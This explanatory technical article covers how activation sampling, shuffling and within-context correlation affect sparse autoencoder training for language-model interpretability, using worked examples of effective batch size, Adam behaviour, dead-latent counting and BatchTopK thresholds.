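# How activation sampling, ordering and context correlation affect the features sparse autoencoders learn

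## How does a sparse autoencoder get its training data?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Its training data consists of vectors, long lists of numbers that the language model produces as it processes text. Researchers have to collect these vectors, choose which ones to keep, store them and put them in some order.

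*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper attributes this to superposition, in which the model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction across many neurons. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

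### From text to activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The stretch of tokens it processes in one pass is the context. The model holds a fixed-length vector for each token (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors and adds something to them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A course page from Bau Lab, a university research group, traces the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents Google DeepMind's large open collection of SAEs, notes that earlier layers can affect later ones only through this stream. Many SAEs therefore train on it.

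An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token, so a context of 1,024 tokens yields 1,024 activations at each layer. The model computes each token's vector partly from the tokens before it, and activations from the same context tend to resemble each other, so they are not independent samples.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder half of an SAE multiplies an activation $x$ by a matrix of weights, adds a bias, and applies a rule that sets most of the results to zero. The result is a list of values $f(x)$, one per latent, and a latent fires when its value is above zero. The decoder has a direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by that latent's value, then adds the results and another bias to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The set of directions is called the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and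 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for the unit the SAE learns and "feature" for the property the language model represents. The distinction matters because a latent can track a feature badly or not track any feature.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,S\big(f(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

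Here $N$ is the number of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty $S$ that grows as the SAE uses its latents more heavily, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to reconstruction. Some designs drop the penalty and limit firing in the encoder instead.

Bricken and colleagues used an L1 penalty, where $S$ is the sum of the latent values. This pushes many latents to zero but also shrinks the ones that should be large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) uses BatchTopK, which keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ activations, so the number of latents kept can vary between activations.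 *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold, and penalises the number of latents that fire.

With BatchTopK, whether a latent fires on one activation depends on which other activations are in the batch. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this batch-dependent selection. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of that switch in transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that reconstruct a layer's output from its input. Their BatchTopK variant left 26.98% of the variance unexplained during training and 29.04% on held-out data with thresholds. They attribute the increase to bursty firing. Each latent's threshold was estimated only from batches in which it fired, which made the threshold too high, especially for latents that rarely fire.

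### How researchers judge the result

L0 is the average number of latents that fire per activation. Explained variance (EV) is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction accounts for. An EV of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation. Some papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 − EV. EV is hard to interpret without L0 because reconstruction gets easier as more latents fire. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) reached an EV of 0.68 with BatchTopK at 32 latents per activation and 0.76 with JumpReLU at about 100, and they sensibly declined to rank the two designs on those numbers.

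Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation during a forward pass. The score is 1 if prediction is as good as in the untouched model and 0 if it is as bad as when zeros replace the activation. Zeros hurt prediction so much that an SAE can score high while still making the model noticeably worse. If the model's loss is 3.0 when intact and 12.0 with zeros, an SAE that raises the loss to 3.5 still scores 94%. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

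*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used suite of tests, includes two further measures that concern the latents themselves. For the automated interpretability score, a language model describes a latent from examples that activate it, and a model acting as judge uses the description to predict which new sequences will activate it. The score is the judge's accuracy. Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept, such as the language of a document. The test picks the few latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, trains a simple classifier on them, and reports the classifier's accuracy. High accuracy from one latent suggests that the SAE has learned a separate latent for the concept.

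An SAE can end up with dead latents, which no longer fire on any training input. In practice, researchers count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired within a set number of tokens. Gao and colleagues used 10 million tokens and found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. Bricken and colleagues list redundant data among the causes, meaning too many tokens from each context or repeated passes over the same activations.

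Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small dictionary is divided into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, as when "math" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". Splitting can be harmless, but feature absorption is more troublesome. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named it in *A is for Absorption*, where they found a latent that fired on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" had absorbed the "starts with S" direction, so one fewer latent had to fire and reconstruction was no worse. Anyone who interpreted the first latent as a detector for the letter S would have been wrong, and its ordinary behaviour would not have revealed the mistake. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of the SAEBench scores, excludes absorption on the ground that it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality.

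### One text on its way through the pipeline

Suppose the corpus contains a 1,024-token encyclopedia article on tides. The training script feeds the article to the language model, whose weights stay fixed, and saves the chosen layer's activation for each of the 1,024 tokens.

Before training, Zhuo and colleagues discard any token whose activation is more than 20 times as long as the batch average. Nearly all the discarded tokens are the first in their sequence. OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs*, a guide to an open-source training library, describes activations that have no sequence dimension and that the software shuffles across both texts and positions. The SAE therefore isn't told which text a vector came from or where in that text it appeared.

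Lieberum and colleagues estimate that storing 8 billion activations from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes. A shuffle buffer needs less storage because it holds only a rolling stock of activations from many contexts. The buffer in SAELens, another open-source library, fills up, shuffles its contents, gives out half of them in batches and refills with new activations. According to its documentation, consecutive activations are highly correlated, which can hurt training. Without any mixing, a batch of 2,048 activations could come entirely from the tides article and one other text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a buffer of a million tokens as a way to get a reasonably uniform shuffle without storing the whole dataset.

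In the last step, the SAE reconstructs every activation in the batch, the script computes the loss, and an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This step repeats for each new batch. Bricken and colleagues repeated it a million times with batches of 8,192, or just over 8 billion activations in all.

### The choices along the way

By the time a batch reaches the SAE, somebody has decided, or has accepted a library's default for, each of the following:

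- Which corpus to use. The usual choice is text like that on which the language model itself trained. For chat versions of Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, started from SAEs trained on such text and continued on the models' own replies to user prompts.
- How long a context to give the model. Gao and colleagues used 64 tokens, Bussmann and colleagues at most 128 and Karvonen and colleagues 1,024, while the SAEs in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) trained on sequences of 4,096. The tutorial *Training SAEs* settles on 256, with a comment in the code that larger is better but slower.
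- Which tokens to keep. Lieberum and colleagues drop the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, along with padding. Bussmann and colleagues left the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in, and their SAE spent very few latents on it.
- How many activations to take from each context. A script can keep all of them or a sample, such as the 250 per context that Bricken and colleagues drew from 40 million contexts.
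- What order to present them in, and how thoroughly to mix them.
- Whether to use an activation more than once. Bricken and colleagues thought it important not to, whereas Koriagin and colleagues found replay nearly as good as fresh data once the stored set is large enough.

### Order and selection

Selection and order affect training differently. The loss is an average over activations, and each activation contributes independently of its neighbours in the text, as *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) makes explicit. The order of a fixed set of activations therefore does not affect which SAE has the lowest loss. Selection does affect this, because it determines which activations enter the average and how often.

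A made-up example shows how much this can matter. A corpus has two texts, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 100, and there are two candidate SAEs. SAE A has a loss of 0.2 per activation on the long text and 0.5 on the short one. SAE B has a loss of 0.3 per activation on the long text and 0.1 on the short one.

| Activations kept | Average loss of SAE A | Average loss of SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,100 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
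| 100 from each text | 0.35 | 0.20 |

SAE A is better if the script keeps every activation, and SAE B is better if it takes the same number from each text. Shuffling the activations would not change either row.

Order still matters because the optimiser works on one batch at a time, and the order determines what each batch contains. A batch full of near-duplicates gives a poor estimate of the direction that would lower the overall loss. The loss also has many low points, and the order can affect which one training reaches. Two runs on identical data can therefore settle on different dictionaries, and a latent that dies under one order may survive under another.

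In a BatchTopK SAE, latents compete across the batch, so the loss for each activation depends on which other activations are in its batch. Changing the order of the data therefore slightly changes what the SAE is minimising.

Koriagin and colleagues distinguish the number of unique activations from the total number the optimiser processes, counting repeats. Replaying stored activations raises the total and gives the SAE more chances to fit features already in the stored set, but it cannot add features that the set lacks. An experiment on data quantity therefore has to hold the amount of training constant. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixes the number of optimisation steps and varies only the fraction of each fresh buffer passed to the SAE, from 1% to 100%. It also compares random selection with a method that picks activations that are far apart.

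Shuffling changes the order of the activations but not their contents. If the language model represents two features in the same activation vector, the SAE still receives them together.

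## How similar are activations from the same context?

Shuffling matters more when activations from the same context are more alike. All the tokens in the encyclopedia article on tides share a topic, language and format, and the language model encodes some of that information in each token's activation. Activations also contain information specific to each token, such as which word it is and whether it is a noun or a verb. Other information applies to part of a context, such as the speaker in a chat transcript, who stays the same for a whole turn and then changes.

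### Separating what tokens share

*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) contains a simple way to write this down. At a given layer, the activation of token $t$ in context $c$ is a sum of four vectors:

$$h_{c,t}=\mu+\mathrm{pos}_t+\mathrm{ctx}_c+\mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all activations, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average activation at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average activation in context $c$ minus $\mu$. The residual is whatever remains, which includes the token's identity and anything that lasts for a sentence or paragraph but not the whole context. Neighbouring tokens therefore share more than $\mathrm{ctx}_c$.

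Cosine similarity, the usual measure of likeness, is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. On its own, it measures within-context correlation poorly because every activation contains $\mu$. In both of the made-up models below, which ignore position, the context term has an average squared length of 0.3 and the residual 0.7, so the context accounts for 30% of the variation.

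| Squared length of $\mu$ | Cosine, different contexts | Cosine, same context |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The second model has much higher cosines than the first, but both have the same within-context correlation of 0.3. Subtracting the different-context cosine from the same-context cosine, then dividing the result by one minus the different-context cosine, gives this correlation.

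*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between the final activations of different prompts is about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 in a Pythia model. A cosine similarity of 0.8 between the activations of two tokens from the same text would therefore be strong evidence of shared context in the Llama model but no evidence of it in the Pythia model.

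In some experiments, researchers know what the shared part is. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) studies three settings where each sequence has a known underlying task. Late in the sequence, the task and the current token together account for most of the variance in the activations. Ordinary web text has no task labels, so researchers have to infer the shared part from the activations.

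### How much the preceding activations explain

Lubana and colleagues made three measurements on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using text from the Pile, a large mixed corpus.

The first was autocorrelation, the similarity between a sequence and an earlier part of itself. They took evenly spaced tokens and computed the cosine similarity between each one's activation and those of tokens 5 to 20 positions before it. The typical similarity depended on the tokens' position in the text as well as the distance between them, so it was different for two tokens ten apart near the start than for two tokens ten apart further on.

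To check this, they built a stationary surrogate, which is artificial comparison data whose statistics are the same at every position. They averaged the similarities at each lag over the whole text and used that average at every position. The surrogate's correlation at each lag is therefore constant along the text, whereas the real data's correlation changes as the text goes on. This comparison is little help in judging how strong the correlation is, because the surrogate keeps the average correlation at every lag. Judging strength would require a comparison with activations from other texts.

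The second measurement, intrinsic dimension, does compare texts. At each position $t$ they took activations from many different texts, scaled them to length one, and computed

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}(t)=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^{\top}x'_t)^2\big]}$$

where $x_t$ and $x'_t$ come from two different texts. If the activations at that position spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, the answer is $k$. A value of 100 corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.1 in size between texts, and a value of 9 to about 0.33. The dimension rose steadily with position. It stayed nearly constant in a second surrogate, for which Lubana and colleagues shuffled the positions within each text.

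They take the rise to mean that the model needs more concepts to represent tokens that come later in a text. The rise could also occur if activations from different texts start out similar and diverge as each text builds up its own context. The rise is more trustworthy than the absolute values, which differ widely between plots in Lubana and colleagues. For web text and Gemma 2 2B, one set runs from about 90 to 120 and another from about 6 to 10. Subtracting $\mu$ before the calculation in only one case could produce such a gap.

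For the third measurement, which is the one people quote, Lubana and colleagues subtracted the average activation, then projected each activation onto the subspace spanned by the activations before it. This finds the weighted sum of earlier activations closest to the current one, and they measured the share of the variance it captured. With 500 preceding tokens, the share reached up to 80%. The curves they fitted for the two models pass through about 25% at 10 tokens, 55 to 59% at 100 and 71 to 76% at 500.

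Some of the 80% is due to chance, since any 500-dimensional subspace captures some variance. If the variance were spread evenly across all activation dimensions, 500 random directions would capture 500/2,304, or 22%, in Gemma 2 2B, and 500/4,096, or 12%, in Llama-3.1-8B. Both figures are far below 80%. The paper plots a random-directions baseline and another that uses only the first token.

But the variance isn't spread evenly. If 300 directions hold 80% of it, 500 activations from an unrelated text could cover most of those directions and explain nearly as much. Projecting onto 500 activations from a different text would show how much of the 80% is due to context. Neither baseline does this, so 80% is best treated as an upper bound on the variance explained by shared context.

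The figure can also be high without any two tokens having very similar activations, because the projection fits its weights to the current activation and small overlaps add up. If the 500 earlier activations were mutually perpendicular and each had a cosine of only 0.04 with the current one, together they would explain $500\times0.04^2=0.8$, or 80%, of it.

### Persistence after a latent fires

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) control for context better in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained two kinds of standard SAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka (which nests a small dictionary inside a larger one), on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. They asked whether a latent's direction remains in the language model's activations after the latent has fired.

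Let $p_j^{(t)}$ be the length of the activation at token $t$ along the decoder direction of latent $j$, and let $\bar p_j$ be its average over all tokens. The persistence of the latent at a lag of $\tau$ tokens is

$$R_j(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)}\mid j\text{ fires at }t\big]-\bar p_j}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\mid j\text{ fires at }t\big]-\bar p_j}$$

A hypothetical latent for marine vocabulary has an average projection of 1. If the projection is 5 when the latent fires and has fallen to an average of 2 after 64 tokens, the persistence at lag 64 is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25, meaning that a quarter of the rise above the average remains.

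Luo and colleagues measured persistence at eight lags from 1 to 512 tokens, in documents truncated to 1,024 tokens. As a control, they joined sentences from different documents, never placing two from the same document next to each other. Each sentence in the control still makes sense, but the text as a whole has no consistent topic or style.

In natural documents, the median persistence stayed clearly above zero even at 512 tokens. In the control, it fell to about zero well before that. A power law, $\tau^{-\beta}$, fitted to each decay gave $\beta\approx0.32$ for natural text and 0.87 to 0.92 for the control. Doubling the lag leaves about 80% of the persistence in natural text and a little over half in the control. Between 1 and 512 tokens, the fitted persistence falls to about 14% of its starting value in natural text and to less than 0.5% in the control.

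This is the clearest evidence here that a document's overall context, not just sentence grammar, makes distant activations alike. It covers only fairly common latents, because a latent had to fire at least 256 times to be included. Also, other features that point partly the same way as a latent can keep the projection onto its direction high even when the latent isn't firing.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether latent values from earlier tokens help the SAE reconstruct later activations. They started with the trained SAE's reconstruction and added each latent's usual direction, multiplied by the latent's value $\tau$ tokens earlier and by a fitted weight. They fitted the weights on 200 documents and tested them on 100 others.

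| | Share of error removed, lag 1 | At a longer lag |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% (lag 32) |
| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% (lag 32) |
| Gemma 2 2B, both designs | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (lag 16) |

With latents from the shuffled documents, the gain was slightly negative, so the effect depends on the real context. The BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B leaves 27% of the variance unexplained, so removing 0.4% of that error recovers only about 0.1% of the total variance.

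The gain from using earlier latents can be small even if activations from the same context have a large shared part. The current activation already contains the topic, so the SAE can encode it without using earlier tokens. Earlier latents can only help with what the SAE missed, and this test allowed each latent only one fixed weight. Between 76% and 91% of the weights were positive, so for most latents, firing on the previous token predicts slightly more of the same direction in the current activation.

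### Slow and fast features

Individual latents vary widely around those medians. Luo and colleagues also trained a modified SAE that learns, for each latent, how much of its value to carry over to the next token. Most latents' values faded within a few tokens, but a small fraction faded slowly.

Fast latents fired more often than expected on nouns, and slow latents on punctuation and conjunctions. When the researchers spliced together exam questions from different subjects, the accumulated values of the slowest latents predicted the current subject almost as well as latents chosen using the subject labels. So topic is largely encoded in the slow part, and the model seems to make it especially available at tokens with little meaning of their own.

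An older result supports the same conclusion. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) compares the vectors that BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 assign to the same word in different contexts. The vectors for words such as "the", "of" and "and" varied more across contexts than those for almost any other word.

Lubana and colleagues found a similar division without relying on latents. They treated the activations of a short story as a signal over time and split it by frequency. About half of the signal lay in the lowest tenth of the frequencies, which corresponds to patterns that take 20 tokens or more to repeat. (If they did not subtract $\mu$ first, that half includes it, and $\mu$ is common to all stories.)

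They then compared each half with the latents of standard SAEs, using a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the same tokens are similar in both sets of vectors. The latents scored 0.54 against the fast half and 0.35 to 0.37 against the slow half. Standard SAEs thus reflect what changes from token to token more than what changes slowly, and several newer designs are meant to correct this.

### Does the shared part grow with depth or model size?

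The evidence on depth is mixed. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports that in Llama, the cosine similarity between activations from different prompts barely changes from layer to layer. It also cites a finding by Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) that the similarity within a single prompt rises. Together these suggest that the part of the activations shared within a prompt grows with depth. Work on BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 is consistent with this, since it found that vectors for the same word in different contexts are less alike in higher layers.

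*OrthoRank* (2025) compares tokens within a text in Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Similarity to the first token rose through the layers, while similarity to an ordinary later token showed no consistent trend. Later tokens attend heavily to the first token regardless of its content. The average similarity over all token pairs in a short prompt could therefore rise through the layers partly because of the first token.

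The trend may also reverse in late layers. Lubana and colleagues trained a model that splits each activation into a part predictable from context and a new part. The predictable part dominated in the middle layers but not at layer 26 of Llama, about 81% of the way through. They suggest that late layers discard context no longer needed to choose the next word.

Some people who train SAEs conjecture that activations from the same context have a larger shared part in larger models. A model that predicts each word only from the previous one doesn't need to represent the topic, but a strong model uses all the preceding text, so its activations should contain information about the topic. If the conjecture is right, skipping the shuffle would waste more computation in larger models.

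The argument is plausible, but the measurements don't yet test it. The projection curves for Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B are only a few percentage points apart, and the models differ in width and training as well as size. *OrthoRank* covers models across a tenfold range of sizes but doesn't compare different texts.

*Contextual Representation Learning beyond Masked Language Modeling* (2022) describes a method that pairs each token with one random token from the same sentence and one from another sentence, then averages the cosine similarities separately for the two kinds of pair. The missing experiment would use whole contexts instead of sentences and cover every layer of the Pythia models, which share their training data and differ in size. It would not be hard to run, and it would directly measure how similar activations from the same context are.

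## What does within-context correlation do to training?

At each step, the optimiser uses one batch to estimate the gradient of the average loss over all the data. This estimate is noisier if the batch's 4,096 activations come from just 32 texts than if they are unrelated.

### The effective batch size

Let $g_i$ be the gradient from activation $i$ alone, and let $G$ be the average of these gradients over all the data. The error $g_i - G$ has an average squared length of $\sigma^2$. Two activations from the same context tend to have errors that point the same way. The average dot product of their errors is $r\sigma^2$, where $r$ measures the strength of this tendency. For activations from different contexts, the average dot product is zero.

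Now take a batch of $B$ activations with $m$ from each context. Squaring the error of the batch average produces $B$ terms in which an error multiplies itself, each worth $\sigma^2$, and $B(m-1)$ terms in which it multiplies the error of another activation from the same context, each worth $r\sigma^2$:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \bar g-G\rVert^2=\frac{B\sigma^2+B(m-1)r\sigma^2}{B^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{B}\big(1+(m-1)r\big)$$

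A batch of $n$ independent activations would have an error of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective batch size:

$$B_{\text{eff}}=\frac{B}{1+(m-1)r}$$

Survey statisticians use the same formula for polls that interview several people in each village, and they call the divisor the design effect.

A batch of 4,096 activations, with 128 per context and $r=0.1$, has a divisor of 13.7 and an effective size of about 300. A batch of 131,072 activations, with 64 per context and the same $r$, has a divisor of 7.3 and an effective size of about 18,000.

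| Batch | $r=0$ | $r=0.01$ | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.3$ | $r=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096, from 32 contexts of 128 | 4,096 | 1,800 | 300 | 105 | 32 |
| 131,072, from 2,048 contexts of 64 | 131,072 | 80,000 | 18,000 | 6,600 | 2,048 |

Lengthening the contexts doesn't help much, because the effective batch size stays below the number of contexts divided by $r$ no matter how many tokens each context supplies. For 32 contexts at $r=0.1$, that limit is 320.

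Context length may explain why practitioners disagree about whether shuffling activations matters. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that shuffling mattered with sequences of 2,048 tokens, unlike in earlier work with 128. At $r=0.1$, the effective sample size would be the number of tokens divided by about 206 for the longer sequences and 14 for the shorter ones. The two studies also used different language models, so length may not be the whole explanation.

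### What determines r

The value of 0.1 is an assumption about gradients, so it can't be determined from the similarities between activations. Two activations can share a large topic component that adds little to either gradient because the SAE already reconstructs it well. Two quite different activations can also produce similar gradients for the same latent.

The correlation differs between latents too. Apart from any auxiliary loss, a latent's encoder and decoder weights receive a gradient only from activations on which it fires, so the pattern of firing largely sets $r$. Suppose a latent fires in a share $\pi$ of contexts, and on a randomly scattered share $q$ of the tokens in each of those. The within-context correlation of its firing is

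$$r_{\text{fire}}=\frac{q(1-\pi)}{1-\pi q}$$

For a latent that appears in few contexts, the firing correlation is close to $q$. A latent for marine science that fires on half the tokens of a rare article about the sea has a correlation of about 0.5. A latent for the word "the" fires at a similar rate in nearly every English text, so its correlation is close to zero. The gradient correlation is lower than the firing correlation if the latent's gradients from tokens in the same text point in different directions.

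Someone with a trained SAE could measure $r$ by holding the weights fixed and comparing gradient noise in shuffled and unshuffled batches of the same size. The noise in unshuffled batches is $1+(m-1)r$ times the noise in shuffled ones. To separate noise from signal, they could use the method from *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), which compares the squared lengths of language-model training gradients at batch sizes of 1 and 64, averaged over 4,096 batches.

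### Features that arrive in bursts

In addition to the problem of noise, a batch can miss a rare feature altogether. Suppose a feature is present in 1% of contexts and on 10% of the tokens in those contexts, so that it occurs on one token in a thousand overall.

An unshuffled batch of 32 contexts lacks the feature with probability $0.99^{32}$, or about 72%. A batch of 4,096 activations drawn at random from a very large pool lacks it with probability $0.999^{4096}$, or 1.7%. Both kinds of batch average about four occurrences. Shuffled batches usually contain between two and six, while unshuffled batches usually contain none and average about 15 when the feature appears. An unshuffled batch of two 2,048-token contexts would lack the feature 98% of the time.

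A latent that tracked this feature perfectly would have a firing correlation of 0.099, so the example closely matches $r=0.1$. The same uneven supply of examples can affect three other parts of training.

### Adam's running averages

Most people train SAEs with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. Adam moves each weight by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. With the settings Gao and colleagues used, each update keeps 90% of the old gradient average and 99.9% of the old squared-gradient average, so the first mainly reflects roughly the last ten batches and the second roughly the last thousand.

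Bursts raise the average squared gradient without raising the average gradient. If every token that activates the latent firing in 1% of contexts contributes the same gradient, the calculation gives average steps without shuffling that are 54% of their size with shuffling. A token-like latent's steps don't shrink this way. Raising the learning rate would speed up the bursty latent but might make the others overshoot, so no single learning rate can fully compensate for all of them.

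Rarer features cause a different problem. A feature found in one context per 100,000 appears about once every 3,125 unshuffled batches of 32 contexts. By then, Adam's running average of squared gradients has shrunk to about 4% of its value after the last burst. The next burst can therefore move each weight by about three times the learning rate in one step, and Adam keeps moving it over the next few dozen batches, for a total of around 30 times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a single text could shift a unit-length direction in a 768-dimensional model by up to about 9% of its length.

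Those figures are derived from Adam's update rule, but researchers have observed part of the mechanism directly. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) logged updates in a sparse network trained on images and found that Adam kept changing neurons that no input activated, an effect the paper calls stale momentum. Gradient descent with momentum did this less, and plain gradient descent avoids the problem because it keeps no running average of past gradients.

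*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes dead latents in SAEs partly to stale momentum, which it says accumulates while a latent is inactive. It reports that SparseAdam, which updates a latent's weights and averages only when that latent is active, substantially reduces the number of dead latents. Under Adam's rule, however, a zero gradient makes both averages shrink. The likelier problem is that a latent's weights keep moving after a burst of activity, then take an oversized step at the next burst. Gao and colleagues saw no major benefit from tuning Adam's two decay settings, which suggests that the effect was modest in their setup. Neither paper varied the order of texts, so the link between unshuffled text and stale momentum in SAEs is inferred rather than tested.

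### Dead-latent counters

With Gao and colleagues' limit of 10 million tokens, the training code would almost never flag as dead a good latent for the feature found in 1% of contexts. It is more likely to flag one for the feature found in one context per 100,000.

Ten million tokens make up 78,125 contexts of 128 tokens. The chance that none of them contains the feature is 46%, so a working latent for it would often look dead. A full shuffle would reduce the chance to less than 0.01%, because it would spread the feature's tokens across the dataset. A buffer of a million activations would hardly help, because it spreads each text's activations over a stretch much shorter than the counter's window.

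The consequences of a mistaken flag depend on what the code does with flagged latents. Gao and colleagues add a small auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains flagged latents to reconstruct whatever the rest of the SAE missed. A mistakenly flagged latent therefore receives an extra, possibly irrelevant gradient. Resampling, an older method, replaces a flagged latent's weights, so a mistaken flag would erase what the latent had learned.

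Latents are sometimes flagged as dead by mistake. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, found that some latents counted as dead still fired, but much less often than its counting window required. The paper takes this as a sign that the SAEs had settled into poor solutions. It does not test whether text order produces more of these cases.

### The shared cut-off in BatchTopK

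Lubana and colleagues show mathematically that all the activations in a BatchTopK batch share one sparsity multiplier. The mix of texts in the batch therefore affects how many latents each activation keeps.

Suppose 10% of contexts are computer code. At the usual cut-off, a code token keeps 68 latents and a prose token keeps 28, for an average equal to the target of 32. The share of code tokens typically varies by about half a percentage point between shuffled batches of 4,096 tokens, but by about five points between unshuffled batches of 32 contexts.

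Around 3% of the unshuffled batches contain no code, and in these the cut-off falls until prose tokens average 32 latents. In a batch with twice the usual share of code, the usual cut-off would let through an average of 36 latents per token, so it rises until about a ninth of them drop out. A weak latent on a prose token can therefore gain or lose its training signal depending on how much unrelated code is in the batch.

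The variation also affects the fixed threshold that replaces the batch cut-off after training. Bussmann and colleagues average the smallest surviving latent value over several batches. The code in *Training SAEs* instead keeps a running average that gives the most recent batches the most weight, so an unshuffled run could end with a threshold that reflects its last few texts.

All of this follows from how the cut-off works. The closest observation comes from Zhuo and colleagues, who measured a rise in unexplained variance when they switched from batch selection to fixed thresholds and attributed it to bursty firing. They didn't compare shuffled with unshuffled training.

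### Why shuffled and unshuffled training should reach similar solutions

None of this means that unshuffled training is aiming at a different target. If the contexts arrive in random order, every activation is equally likely to land in a given batch, whether the batch contains 32 whole contexts or 4,096 scattered tokens. The average gradient over all possible batches is $G$ in both cases. Correlation makes individual estimates less accurate but doesn't bias them. (BatchTopK, with its shared cut-off, is a partial exception.)

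Small learning rates let the errors cancel, because the weights barely change from one batch to the next and the optimiser in effect averages the gradients of many consecutive batches. With plain gradient descent, about 14 unshuffled batches at a fourteenth of the learning rate would have the same effect as one shuffled batch in the first example above. Training would end up in much the same place but need up to 14 times as much computation.

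In *Stochastic Gradient Descent without Full Data Shuffle* (2022), Xu, Qiu and colleagues proved a related result for data stored in blocks of similar records. Their factor $h_D$ measures how clustered the blocks are. It equals 1 when the records are fully mixed and equals the block size when every record in a block is identical. If each context is a block, $h_D$ plays the same role as $1+(m-1)r$. When training loads one random block at a time, the number of examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to $h_D$, both for bowl-shaped losses and for the more complicated losses of neural networks. The proofs assume smooth losses and plain gradient descent, so they are only a guide to SAEs trained with hard cut-offs and Adam.

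The contexts themselves need to be in random order. Xu and colleagues also tested data in which all the negative examples came before the positive ones, and training without a shuffle gave much lower accuracy. On data already in random order, skipping the shuffle did no harm. An SAE corpus that listed all its code before its encyclopedia articles would resemble the sorted data. Keeping each text intact but randomising the order of the texts departs much less from random order.

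Gao and colleagues observed something similar with batch size, which also changes gradient noise. Batch size made little difference to the loss an SAE reached at convergence once they had tuned the other settings, but it substantially affected the best loss the SAE could reach with a given amount of computation. The same was true of gradient clipping, which limits unusually large updates. If correlation acts mainly like a smaller batch, shuffling should follow the same pattern.

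### A similar loss does not mean the same features

The loss has many low points, and reducing noise doesn't determine which one training reaches. Xu and colleagues' theorem for such non-convex losses guarantees only that the gradient becomes small, and it is small near every low point.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) isolated the effect of the starting weights by training two SAEs with 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if they matched it to the same latent in the other SAE by both encoder and decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared, and 30% were shared for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B.

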